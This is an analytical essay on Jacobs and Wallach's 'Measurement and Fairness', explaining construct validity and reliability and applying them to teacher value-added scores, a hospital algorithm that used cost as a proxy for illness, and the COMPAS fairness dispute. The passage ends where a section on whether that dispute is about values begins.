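# Jacobs and Wallach's "Measurement and Fairness": construct validity in AI systems

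## The paper's argument and its tests of validity

*Measurement and Fairness*, by Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, is about computational systems that assign numbers to qualities that can't be observed directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Social scientists have argued for about a century over whether such numbers measure what they are supposed to, and have developed a theory of measurement and a set of checks as a result. Jacobs and Wallach propose that computer scientists use both to find out why some systems treat people unfairly. They posted the paper in December 2019 and published it in March 2021 at FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They wrote it for computer scientists, and they acknowledge in a footnote that quantitative social scientists will already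 know the material and may wonder why anyone needed to write it down.

Jacobs and Wallach make two claims. The first is that people are harmed when a system measures something slightly different from what its makers say it measures. They argue that many of the harms discussed in the research literature on fairness are "direct results of such mismatches", though they don't estimate the proportion.

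The second claim is about the meaning of fairness. Computer scientists have proposed a number of mathematical definitions of fairness and have argued at length over which is right. Jacobs and Wallach say that these arguments are about what fairness is, not how best to turn it into a formula. Two people who agree on what fairness is can still disagree about the formula, and testing might settle that disagreement. In the well-known disputes, such as the one over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, the two sides want different things from a fair system, so they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach add that the mathematics hides this choice of values from the people the system will affect.

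### Constructs, operationalizations and measurement models

A *construct* is an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. An *operationalization* is the procedure or formula that turns it into numbers. It is usually a *measurement model*, a statistical model that links the construct to observable data.

Jacobs and Wallach start with height. This is a slightly odd choice, since anyone can see height, and they say as much, but it makes the assumptions easy to spot. Do shoes count? Does hair? If a person uses a wheelchair, is standing height even the right quantity? Once those questions have answers, a reading from a ruler looks like this:

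measurement = true height + error

Jacobs and Wallach write the *n*th of *N* readings as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. The true height is a latent variable, meaning that it appears in the equation but not in the data. If the errors scatter evenly around zero (Jacobs and Wallach assume a normal distribution with a small variance), their average approaches zero as the number of readings grows, so the average reading approaches h.

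Jacobs and Wallach cite a study by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do it more often and by more. Unlike the ruler's errors, these have an average, b, that isn't zero. The average report therefore approaches h + b instead of the true height h, and more data makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Because b is larger for men, comparisons between the sexes are biased too. In a hypothetical case where men add 2 centimetres on average and women add 1, even a million profiles would show a gap between the sexes that is 1 centimetre too wide.

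Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, can't be measured directly. The simplest approach is to use income as a *proxy*. This assumes that status equals income, s = i, and that the records give income without error, î = i. Together, these assumptions imply that s = î, so a person's recorded income is their status. Few people would accept this if they saw it written down. The first equation is also only one possibility. One could instead write i = 4s², or let income vary at random around status, and each version commits its user to something different. "All proxies are measurement models," Jacobs (2021) said in her April talk, *Measurement as governance*. Someone who uses a proxy without writing down a model is still using one, but hasn't examined it.

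The second equation can cause harm by itself. Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, depends on a claimant's monthly income, which the system calculated by adding up the wages that reached the claimant's account during a one-month window that opened when they made the claim. In an example from Human Rights Watch, whose report Jacobs and Wallach draw on, someone earning £1,000 a month is paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. Both payments fall inside one window, so the system counts £2,000 as a month's wage and cuts the benefit for May. The system added the payments correctly but wrongly assumed that wages received within a month are wages for a month, which harmed people with irregular paydays most.

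### Reliability and the seven aspects of validity

*Construct reliability* is the degree to which similar inputs, at different times, give similar measurements. Jacobs and Wallach keep only one form of it, *test-retest reliability*, which means that if the construct has not changed, a later measurement should give the same number. They leave out agreement between human raters, which matters less for automatic scoring, and agreement among a model's inputs, for which they found no case of harm. A test-retest check would have revealed the Universal Credit error, because if the window opened on 1 April instead, the same claimant's measured income would drop from £2,000 to £1,000.

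A change in a measurement does not always mean the measurement is faulty, since the construct itself may have changed. Most adults, for example, get shorter as they age. Consistent measurements can also be wrong. If a man adds 3 centimetres to his height on every dating profile, the heights he reports are reliable but inaccurate.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct named. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, one of which, content validity, has three parts. Put to the income proxy, they yield questions like these:

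| Aspect | What it concerns | A question for income as a proxy for status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the measurements look plausible | Does a chief executive come out above a barista? |
| Content validity: contestedness | Whether the construct has rival understandings, and which one the procedure follows | Does "status" mean command of resources, or standing in other people's eyes? |
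| Content validity: substantive | Whether the procedure takes in all the relevant properties and no others | Where are wealth, education and occupation? |
| Content validity: structural | Whether the formula matches the way those properties relate to the construct | Does another £10,000 a year raise the executive's status as much as the barista's? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct | Does income rank people much as a fuller index of status does? |
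| Discriminant validity | Whether the measure tracks other constructs only as far as those constructs are related to its own | Does income follow gender more closely, or race less closely, than status does? |
| Predictive validity | Whether the measurements predict related things that the procedure left out | Does income tell anything about what people buy? |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct | Do people on lower incomes have worse health, as people of lower status do? |
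| Consequential validity | What using the measurements does to people and to the construct itself | If a university gives grants by income alone, who loses, and do families rearrange their pay? |

Income easily passes the first test, face validity, but this shows little because face validity is a matter of impression and mainly serves to rule out absurd measures. Income does badly on content validity. An artist with a fortune and almost no earnings has a higher status than their income suggests. The health question turns up a similar exception, since students from rich families often have low incomes and good health, partly because they are young and partly because they can get care. In both cases the proxy misses wealth. Jacobs and Wallach intend the tests to be used this way: when one gives an odd result, investigators should go back and look for what the operationalization left out.

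Some of the tests are easy to misread. Convergent validity requires a trusted measure for comparison, but there is no reason to build a new measure that matches the old one exactly, so the two should differ slightly, for defensible reasons. Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw, as when two crime-risk scores both count arrests. Discriminant validity is hard to assess for a construct like socioeconomic status, which is related to almost everything. In the United States, a measure of it should correlate somewhat with race, and the absence of any correlation would be a warning sign. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry and that some traditions merge the two.

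None of these tests has a pass mark. Validity comes in degrees and people have to argue for it, which Jacobs and Wallach call "a key feature, not a bug". For example, the income proxy may be good enough for a survey of national health but still be a poor basis for deciding one student's grant.

Computer scientists usually check a model differently, by holding back part of the data and seeing how well the model predicts it. That is a sensible check on the prediction, but it compares the model's output with the recorded target, which is itself the proxy. A model that predicted everyone's income perfectly from postcode and job title would pass, but this wouldn't show whether income is a good proxy for status. Likewise, a hospital model can predict costs very well when it was meant to identify who is ill. Predictive validity is a different test, because the thing predicted has to lie outside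 the operationalization. In her 2021 talk, Jacobs classed prediction on held-out data as a form of reliability.

### What the authors borrowed and what they added

Most of this is old, and Jacobs and Wallach don't claim otherwise. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955. They tied the meaning of a construct to its "nomological network", the web of lawlike connections between it, other constructs and things people can observe. *Clarifying the concept of validity*, a later review of the term's history, traces the idea from there through Jane Loevinger in 1957 to Samuel Messick in 1989, who widened it to include the social consequences of testing. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) distinguishes six aspects of construct validity: content, substantive, structural, generalizability, external and consequential.

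Jacobs and Wallach took structural validity from Loevinger and Messick. They took the rough analogy between reliability and statistical precision, and between validity and the absence of statistical bias, from the political scientist Simon Jackman. Quinn and colleagues, also political scientists, supplied the plainest statement of reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) and validity (whether it is right), as well as the puzzle about convergent validity. In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier, who belong to the same tradition, separated the broad background meaning of a concept from the specific version that a researcher sets out to measure. Their distinction is close to the demand that a system's makers state which understanding of a construct they have adopted, although the 2021 paper does not cite their article.

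Jacobs and Wallach's own contribution is their selection of validity tests and how they used them. They made contestedness part of content validity, so a measure of a disputed construct can still be valid if its makers say which understanding of it they follow. They applied all the tests to known cases of harm. They also dropped generalizability as a separate heading, which is a little surprising in a paper on fairness, because Messick used that heading for, among other things, whether a score means the same in different population groups.

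### Do consequences belong to validity?

Specialists in testing disagree about the seventh aspect. Messick held that the outcomes of using a test carry values, and that those values both come from the meaning of the scores and contribute to it, so nobody can judge the meaning without considering the outcomes. But he qualified this more than his followers sometimes do. He rejected "consequential validity" as the name of a separate type of validity. Jacobs and Wallach use the name and credit him with introducing it, though they too treat it as one aspect of a whole. He also held that bad consequences count against the validity of using a test only when they come from a defect in the measurement. Either the test leaves out part of the construct, or it also measures something irrelevant, as when a history exam is so wordy that it penalises poor readers who know the history. If a sound test reveals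 a real difference and people suffer from what others then do about it, Messick called that a problem of social policy.

Critics thought that even this made the word "validity" cover too much. Welner lists W. James Popham, William Mehrens and Lorrie Shepard among the participants in the debate of 1997 and 1998. In his article, Popham accepted that test-makers should care about consequences but denied that they were part of validity. Mehrens thought it "unwise" to mix up the quality of a measurement with the wisdom of the decisions based on it.

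Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) made the more radical attack in *The Concept of Validity*. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat moves the mercury, regardless of how anyone uses the reading.

Denny Borsboom had worked out the supporting argument in his 2003 doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. In one of his cases, a medical school selects trainees from several ethnic groups by IQ score. The school wants a test that measures intelligence in the same way in every group, the trainees who will do the job best, and one cut-off for everybody. If intelligence varies more within one group than within another, the school generally cannot have all three. A test that measures intelligence in the same way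 in every group will predict job performance differently in each, so picking the best performers might mean a cut-off of 115 for one group and 120 for another, which most people would call unfair. A single cut-off would make the selection worse, and a test that predicts performance in the same way in every group would be a biased measure of intelligence. Borsboom concludes that scientific soundness, usefulness and social benefit cannot be added up into a total called validity, because more of one can mean less of another.

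Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) put the point more bluntly in *Frankenstein's validity monster*. They treat whether a test measures what it should as a question of truth, whether there are good grounds for thinking so as a question of evidence, and whether anyone should use it as a question of ethics. Good answers to one cannot make up for bad answers to another. They also quote Cizek, a fellow critic, who found no evidence that anyone had produced the single integrated judgment that Messick's theory calls for.

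Messick had answered part of this in advance. He wrote that values had always been part of testing, starting with the labels testers give their constructs, and that a theory mentioning them at least opens them to debate. Shepard (2016) defended a moderate version, in which validation includes examining a test's intended and unintended effects but not everything else that shapes how people use the data. Jacobs and Wallach also rely on the argument that measurements change what they measure. For example, once teachers' jobs depend on their pupils' test scores, teachers teach to the test. This seems the best reply, because it works even on Borsboom's account of validity. If the scores now result from drilling for the test, their causes have changed, and a consequence of using the test has altered what it measures.

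One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples of consequential validity is a kitchen designer who sets the worktop by a person's standing height, which puts it out of reach of someone in a wheelchair. The measurement of standing height is sound, so a critic would say that the designer used a valid measure badly. Jacobs and Wallach can answer that the designer needed to measure comfortable working height, and that standing height is a poor operationalization of that construct. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the choice between them depends on which construct we think the designer was measuring.

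Adopting Borsboom's definition would remove more from the framework than its seventh aspect. On his account validity is all or nothing, and a test that is biased against a group can still be valid, since it may respond to both intelligence and familiarity with English vocabulary. He takes such faults seriously but gives them other names and doesn't count them as failures of validity. His account would also exclude the income example. Thermometer readings depend on temperature, whereas status depends on income and education, which make it up, so status is "not, properly speaking, measured but constructed". Whether an index of status should include wealth then becomes a question of convention and usefulness. This is probably a smaller problem for the framework than it sounds, because people would still have to ask what the index is for and whom it misplaces.

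Specialists still disagree about what validity means. Newton and Shaw (2016) quote a description of it as "a conceptual animal at war with itself", and Zumbo (2023), in *A dialectic on validity*, still found no agreed definition. The disagreement over whether harmful uses of a measure count as failures of validity is important for Jacobs and Wallach's first claim. If all of them do, then saying that harms come from such failures is true by definition, and no case could count against it. Messick's narrower rule makes the claim testable. Anyone who blames a harm on a mismatch has to show what the measure left out or wrongly included, and it would help to show that correcting the measure reduces the harm.

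## Teacher scores and health-care costs: do mismatches explain the harms?

Two of Jacobs and Wallach's examples have enough data to test the first claim by Messick's rule: value-added scores for teachers and a hospital algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost. The hospital case is much stronger.

### How a pupil's score becomes a teacher's score

A value-added model uses changes in pupils' test scores to estimate how much their teacher contributed. Jacobs and Wallach examine the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS that is in wide use across the United States. In simplified form, its main model is:

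pupil's score = district average + weighted effects of present and past teachers + error

Each teacher's weight is the share of the pupil's lessons in the subject that they taught, so two teachers who split a class equally each get a weight of one half. Past teachers stay in the sum because a good fourth-grade teacher may still be raising a pupil's marks in fifth grade. Every teacher's estimate starts at average and moves away only as evidence builds up.

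The formula has no term for the pupil's home, health or school. Suppose the district average in fifth-grade maths is 500 points. A girl's fourth-grade teacher had an effect of +4, and her present teacher, who gives all her maths lessons, has a true effect of +3. In an ordinary year she would score about 507. But her family loses its flat in January, which lowers her score by 15 points to 492. The formula gives 504 before the present teacher's effect is added, so the 12-point shortfall can be assigned only to that effect or to the error.

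With one pupil, nearly all of it goes into the error and barely affects the teacher's score. But the model assumes that errors average zero, which holds only if such troubles are spread evenly across classes. If ten of the teacher's 25 pupils lose 15 points each, the class average falls by 6, and a teacher who added 3 points per pupil appears to have taken 3 away. The model's starting assumption would shrink that figure towards zero, but the figure would still be negative. More data doesn't help, for the same reason it didn't help with heights on dating websites. A disadvantage that held the same pupils back equally in earlier years matters less, because the model works from changes in scores.

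### The evidence on teachers

Jacobs and Wallach take two cases from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City middle-school teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, lost her job after a low score, although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Clifford's scores bear on test-retest reliability, since hardly anyone improves that much in a year, and Wysocki's score bears on convergent validity.

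These two people's stories are well known because they are striking. Jacobs and Wallach don't say that EVAAS produced either score. They also offer no evidence that Wysocki's reviews were a valid measure of effectiveness, which a test of convergent validity would require.

Measured correlations give a better idea of how stable the scores are. *The Intertemporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey et al., 2009) found year-to-year correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary school teachers in Florida and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers. These are low for a score that can end someone's career. Even with correlations this low, Clifford is an extreme case. If the scores are percentile ranks, the underlying estimates are normally distributed, and the correlation is 0.4, a teacher at the 6th percentile would typically be at about the 27th the following year, and only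 about one in 200 would reach the 96th. A city with thousands of teachers will have a few such cases, and books tend to feature them because they are extreme.

The third piece of evidence is more systematic and does concern EVAAS. Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger (2020) found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more pupils who were non-white, poor, learning English or in special education. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this under consequences, but it bears at least as much on discriminant validity, because a measure of teaching shouldn't correlate with pupils' poverty unless better teachers avoid poor schools. Jacobs and Wallach mention that possibility and call bias "far more likely", but they have no evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

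Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff provided roughly the right kind of evidence in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014), a pair of papers that linked school records to tax records for more than a million children. When teachers changed schools, pupils' results rose or fell by about as much as the teachers' earlier scores predicted, so the economists concluded that models that account for pupils' past results have little bias. Jesse Rothstein, another economist, has disputed this. Chetty and his colleagues also found that pupils of high-scoring teachers were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

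This is good evidence of predictive validity, since none of those outcomes is used to calculate the score. It also counts against Jacobs and Wallach's view that scores that fluctuate so much are "extremely unlikely" to support most interesting hypotheses about teacher effectiveness. It doesn't show that EVAAS is valid, because Chetty and his co-authors built their own model.

Both sets of findings can be true. Random error averages out over thousands of teachers, so a score can be informative for research and still be mostly noise for one teacher in one year. Wysocki's employer may have measured the wrong thing, or it may have used a roughly valid measure and ignored its margin of error. Jacobs and Wallach treat poor reliability as a sign of a possible mismatch, but an unreliable measure can still measure the right thing. The teacher case therefore gives their first claim only modest support.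 People were harmed and the measure was doubtful, but it isn't clear that a mismatch caused the harm.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

Critics of teacher scores usually lack the kind of data that researchers had for the hospital algorithm: its inputs, its predictions and a separate record of how ill people were. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial product that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. This one used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th.

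The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues counted each patient's active chronic conditions and compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

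The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The problem was that equally ill patients received different care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, with fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were.

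Jacobs and Wallach present this partly as a failure of discriminant validity. They write that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, fewer than one would expect given racial disparities in health. This argument is weak by itself, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so the algorithm already selected them at a higher rate than White patients. The fault appears only when one compares how ill Black and White patients were at equal scores, a comparison Jacobs and Wallach also report, under predictive validity.

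Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but not what a working algorithm could do, so they also trained three new models on the hospital's data, varying only the label (the outcome a model learns to predict). The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

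| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. Doctors' judgment had much less effect on that share. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

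The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is the best support for the first claim, because most of the disparity disappeared once the researchers identified what the proxy had missed and added some of it to the label.

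Obermeyer and colleagues measured the disparity in who gets chosen, not whether anyone's health improved. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme is meant for the people who would benefit most, and hospitals assume those are the sickest. Jacobs and Wallach think the hospitals were at least clear that they were trying to measure need. That seems a little generous, since Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme also existed to save money, and for that purpose cost is reasonable to predict.

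Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. American law can excuse a policy that harms one group more than another if the policy is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) built a statistical test of that defence in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*. They applied the test to the hospital algorithm and found that large gains in fairness were possible with no loss of accuracy, but they could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible with no loss of fairness.

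In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic records that the original team had released to protect patients' privacy. They converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patients by the features that predict it. They detected no overall error, but the score predicted too little illness for both races among the sickest third of patient-years, and too much elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between the races remained within it. So some of the racial disparity arose because the score understated severe illness in general, and a correction for race alone would still understate illness in very sick White patients.

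### Bad proxies and Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor proxy for illness in the hospital's algorithm even though nobody was trying to manipulate it. Teacher scores can go wrong in this way too, as in the case of the girl whose family lost its flat, but they can also be distorted by teaching to the test. A test that fairly measures what pupils know under ordinary teaching will measure it less well after months of drilling. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools also manipulated their scores.

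This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Wallach describe the effect without naming the law. The psychologist Donald Campbell had made the same point about achievement tests in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), arguing that they can be useful indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when scores become the goal. Campbell and a co-author had also introduced convergent and discriminant validity in 1959. Chetty and his co-authors gave a similar warning about value-added scores, so their favourable results may not hold where a teacher's job depends on the score.

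The two faults need different remedies. A better label fixed most of the hospital's problem, but teachers can drill students for a better test too. In EVAAS, if a fourth-grade teacher raises scores by drilling and the gain fades over the summer, the loss counts against the fifth-grade teacher because the formula has no term for fading.

Optimization can also widen the gap when nobody changes their behaviour. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that extra information can make a model better at predicting a proxy but worse at predicting the real outcome. Their main example concerns arrests, but the same thing can happen in medicine. Suppose two patients cost the same last year, but one lives beside a clinic and the other lives an hour's drive away. The distant patient probably had to be sicker to run up the same bill.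 Distance therefore predicts lower costs next year, even though it indicates more illness between these two patients. A model that uses distance will forecast costs better and give the sicker patient a lower score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers should drop a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. But developers usually turn to a proxy because they can't see the true outcome, which makes this rule hard to apply.

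The hospital programme may also have changed how well cost served as a proxy for illness. A reanalysis in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that cost misclassified illness at different rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients, probably because enrolled patients get closer supervision, which costs more even when they are no sicker. A model trained on the next year's costs would then learn partly from the effects of the programme's previous selection of patients.

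### Could anyone have found these faults first?

Jacobs and Wallach say that their framework helps people anticipate harms, but they demonstrate it on systems whose faults other people had already exposed. Once a fault is known, it is easy to pick out the validity question that would have revealed it. A team that asked all the validity questions about a new system would have a long list of possible problems, many of which might never occur. Jacobs and Wallach don't report a fair test, which would apply the framework to systems with no known faults and count how many of the predicted problems occurred.

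The hospital case gives a partial answer. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so anyone who asked what drives cost besides illness could have found the problem in published research. The manufacturer also had the data to check, as it showed when it repeated the analysis. But the industry was using a check that could not reveal the problem. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Asking the framework's most basic question, whether the recorded target is the thing one cares about, would probably have been enough to find the problem.

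Some researchers have since tried to turn such questions into routine checks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a measure of how learnable the data on each group are. The measure differed clearly between Black and White patients (by 0.47) when predicted total cost defined the high-risk group, but there was no detectable difference when predicted chronic conditions defined it. AEquity could help a developer choose a label in advance, although this demonstration also uses a fault that was already known.

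Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a more general test. A developer lists one or more permitted proxies for the construct and names a forbidden target, such as race. The test then compares the algorithm's loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, on each of them. The algorithm passes if

expected loss on the forbidden target > expected loss on every permitted proxy

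The score has to be worse at predicting race than at predicting any of the things it may legitimately predict, though some correlation with race is allowed. Before the comparison, Coston recalibrates the scores separately for each target, so that the loss reflects the information in the score and not its scale. The burden of proof is on the algorithm, so a pass is evidence that it meets the condition, while a failure is inconclusive and may only mean that the sample was too small.

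Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission-test scores and undergraduate grades. The permitted proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of the students, race was predicted better than any of the three permitted proxies. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

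The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because 93% of the students in this dataset are white. A score with no information could be recalibrated to give every student a 93% chance of being white, with an average logarithmic loss of about 0.25. For a target that splits the class in half, such as above-median grades, the same score would have a loss of 0.69. So even an uninformative score would seem to predict race better than grades, and the recalibration doesn't appear to remove this effect. Another of Coston's figures is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Given one white and one non-white student chosen at random, the model scores the white student higher 89% of the time. The equivalent figure for students with above- and below-median first-year grades is 63%.

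The test might well have missed the problem with the hospital's score. White patients' scores averaged the 50th percentile and Black patients' the 52nd, so the score probably carried little information about race. But Black and white patients with the same score differed in how ill they were, and finding this required comparing the scores with medical records.

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants, with re-arrest within two years as the permitted proxy. COMPAS failed for age (being under 25) and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston acknowledges that a pass would have meant little, because the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail, and an algorithm can predict re-arrest better than race even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime. Researchers also can't repeat the comparison that exposed the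 hospital algorithm, because there is no equivalent of a medical record for the crimes that people actually commit.

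## COMPAS: arrests as a proxy for crime, and the dispute over fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores criminal defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Officials in many American states use it when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. Northpointe (now Equivant) built it around a regression model that uses a defendant's criminal record, criminal associates, drug use and early delinquency, but not race. Critics say that COMPAS measures the wrong thing and that it is unfair to Black defendants, and either complaint could be true without the other.

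### Arrests as a proxy for crime

The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Police fail to catch some people who commit crimes and arrest some who have committed none, so Jacobs and Wallach say this definition lacks content validity. They also make the stronger claim that, by using arrests, COMPAS "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". The thought is that if police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, Black defendants will have more re-arrests in the data, and a score built on those data will overstate their risk.

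Researchers can partly check this claim about the direction of the error, because police also record incidents that never lead to an arrest. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used reports police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept violent offences with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, which left about 3.5 million incidents. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with White offenders and 42% of those with Black offenders.

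| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Jacobs and Wallach's argument depends on police arresting Black offenders at a higher rate than White offenders, but for violent crime the rate is lower. Most of this gap comes from differences between places. In Tennessee, police made arrests in 54% of simple assaults in Nashville but only 26% in Memphis. Within each city, they arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for 51% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, which leads to a statewide gap of 20 percentage points. Detroit has the same effect on Michigan's figures. For simple assault, the average gap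 within a state is 6 points, less than half the overall gap. It is usually smaller still within a single police force, though some of it remains.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police make fewer arrests where more of the offenders are Black, but can't tell from their data which is right. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. If the first reason is right, Jacobs and Wallach have a partial reply, since neglecting Black victims is also racist policing and a score trained on the resulting arrests would reflect it. But the harm would differ from the one Jacobs and Wallach describe, because the score would understate the risk of some Black defendants and mainly hurt their victims, most of whom are also Black.

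The pattern reverses for drug and traffic offences. Police mostly find these offences by looking for them, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. COMPAS counts arrests of every kind, so it probably combines errors that run in both directions. This study can't show which errors are larger in Broward County, Florida, where the best-known COMPAS data come from, because Florida isn't one of the 16 states.

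The study has other limits. The records leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent offences to the police. The records also don't identify wrongful arrests, and they list most Hispanic people as White. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and sometimes the direction of the association between race and arrest depended on which offences they looked at. They warn against quoting any single figure for the effect of race.

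Arrests do mismeasure crime, but "can only" is too strong, because the direction of the error depends on the offence and the place. This also makes the error harder to correct. Some researchers had proposed predicting only arrests for violence, arguing that police have less discretion there. A tool trained that way on Tennessee's records would still tend to understate the risk posed by people from Memphis. It would also understate the risk posed by rapists almost anywhere, because police arrest only about a quarter of the rape suspects in these records.

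### Why the two fairness criteria conflict

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often labelled White defendants low risk. Northpointe disputed parts of the analysis, but mainly argued that a high score was correct about equally often for both groups.

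Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that Northpointe started from people's scores and asked what they went on to do, while ProPublica started from what people did and asked what scores they had received. Northpointe's criterion, *predictive parity*, requires that people labelled high risk reoffend at the same rate in each group. ProPublica's criterion, *error-rate balance*, requires that all groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

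Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect score can't meet both criteria if the groups reoffend at different rates. In Northpointe's main sample, the recorded rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose a score is applied to two groups of 1,000 people. It flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its flags in each group are correct, so it has predictive parity.

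| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 240 |
| All people with a flag | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 200 | 160 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 27% |

The second group has fewer false alarms and more people to spread them over. In general,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

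where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are correct, and t is the share of reoffenders with a flag. If v and t are the same in both groups and p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The only escape is a score whose flags are always right, which makes the middle term zero.

Any way of equalizing the false positive rates creates another inequality. Flagging 80 more non-reoffenders in the second group would raise its false positive rate to 40%, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. Alternatively, the score could flag fewer people in the first group until its false positive rate fell to 27%. To keep 60% of those flags correct, it could flag only 200 of the group's 500 reoffenders, or 40%, compared with 60% in the second group.

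This arithmetic weakens Jacobs and Wallach's claim, in their discussion of validity, that the use of arrests led to the disparities ProPublica found. Different reoffending rates would produce a gap in error rates even if the police recorded every crime accurately. The use of arrests is responsible for the gap only to the extent that biased policing explains the difference between 51% and 39%, and Jacobs and Wallach don't show how much of that difference it explains.

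### Is the disagreement about values?

Jacobs and Wallach read this as a dispute about values: whether a score should mean the same thing for both groups (predictive parity) or both groups should have similar error rates (error-rate balance).

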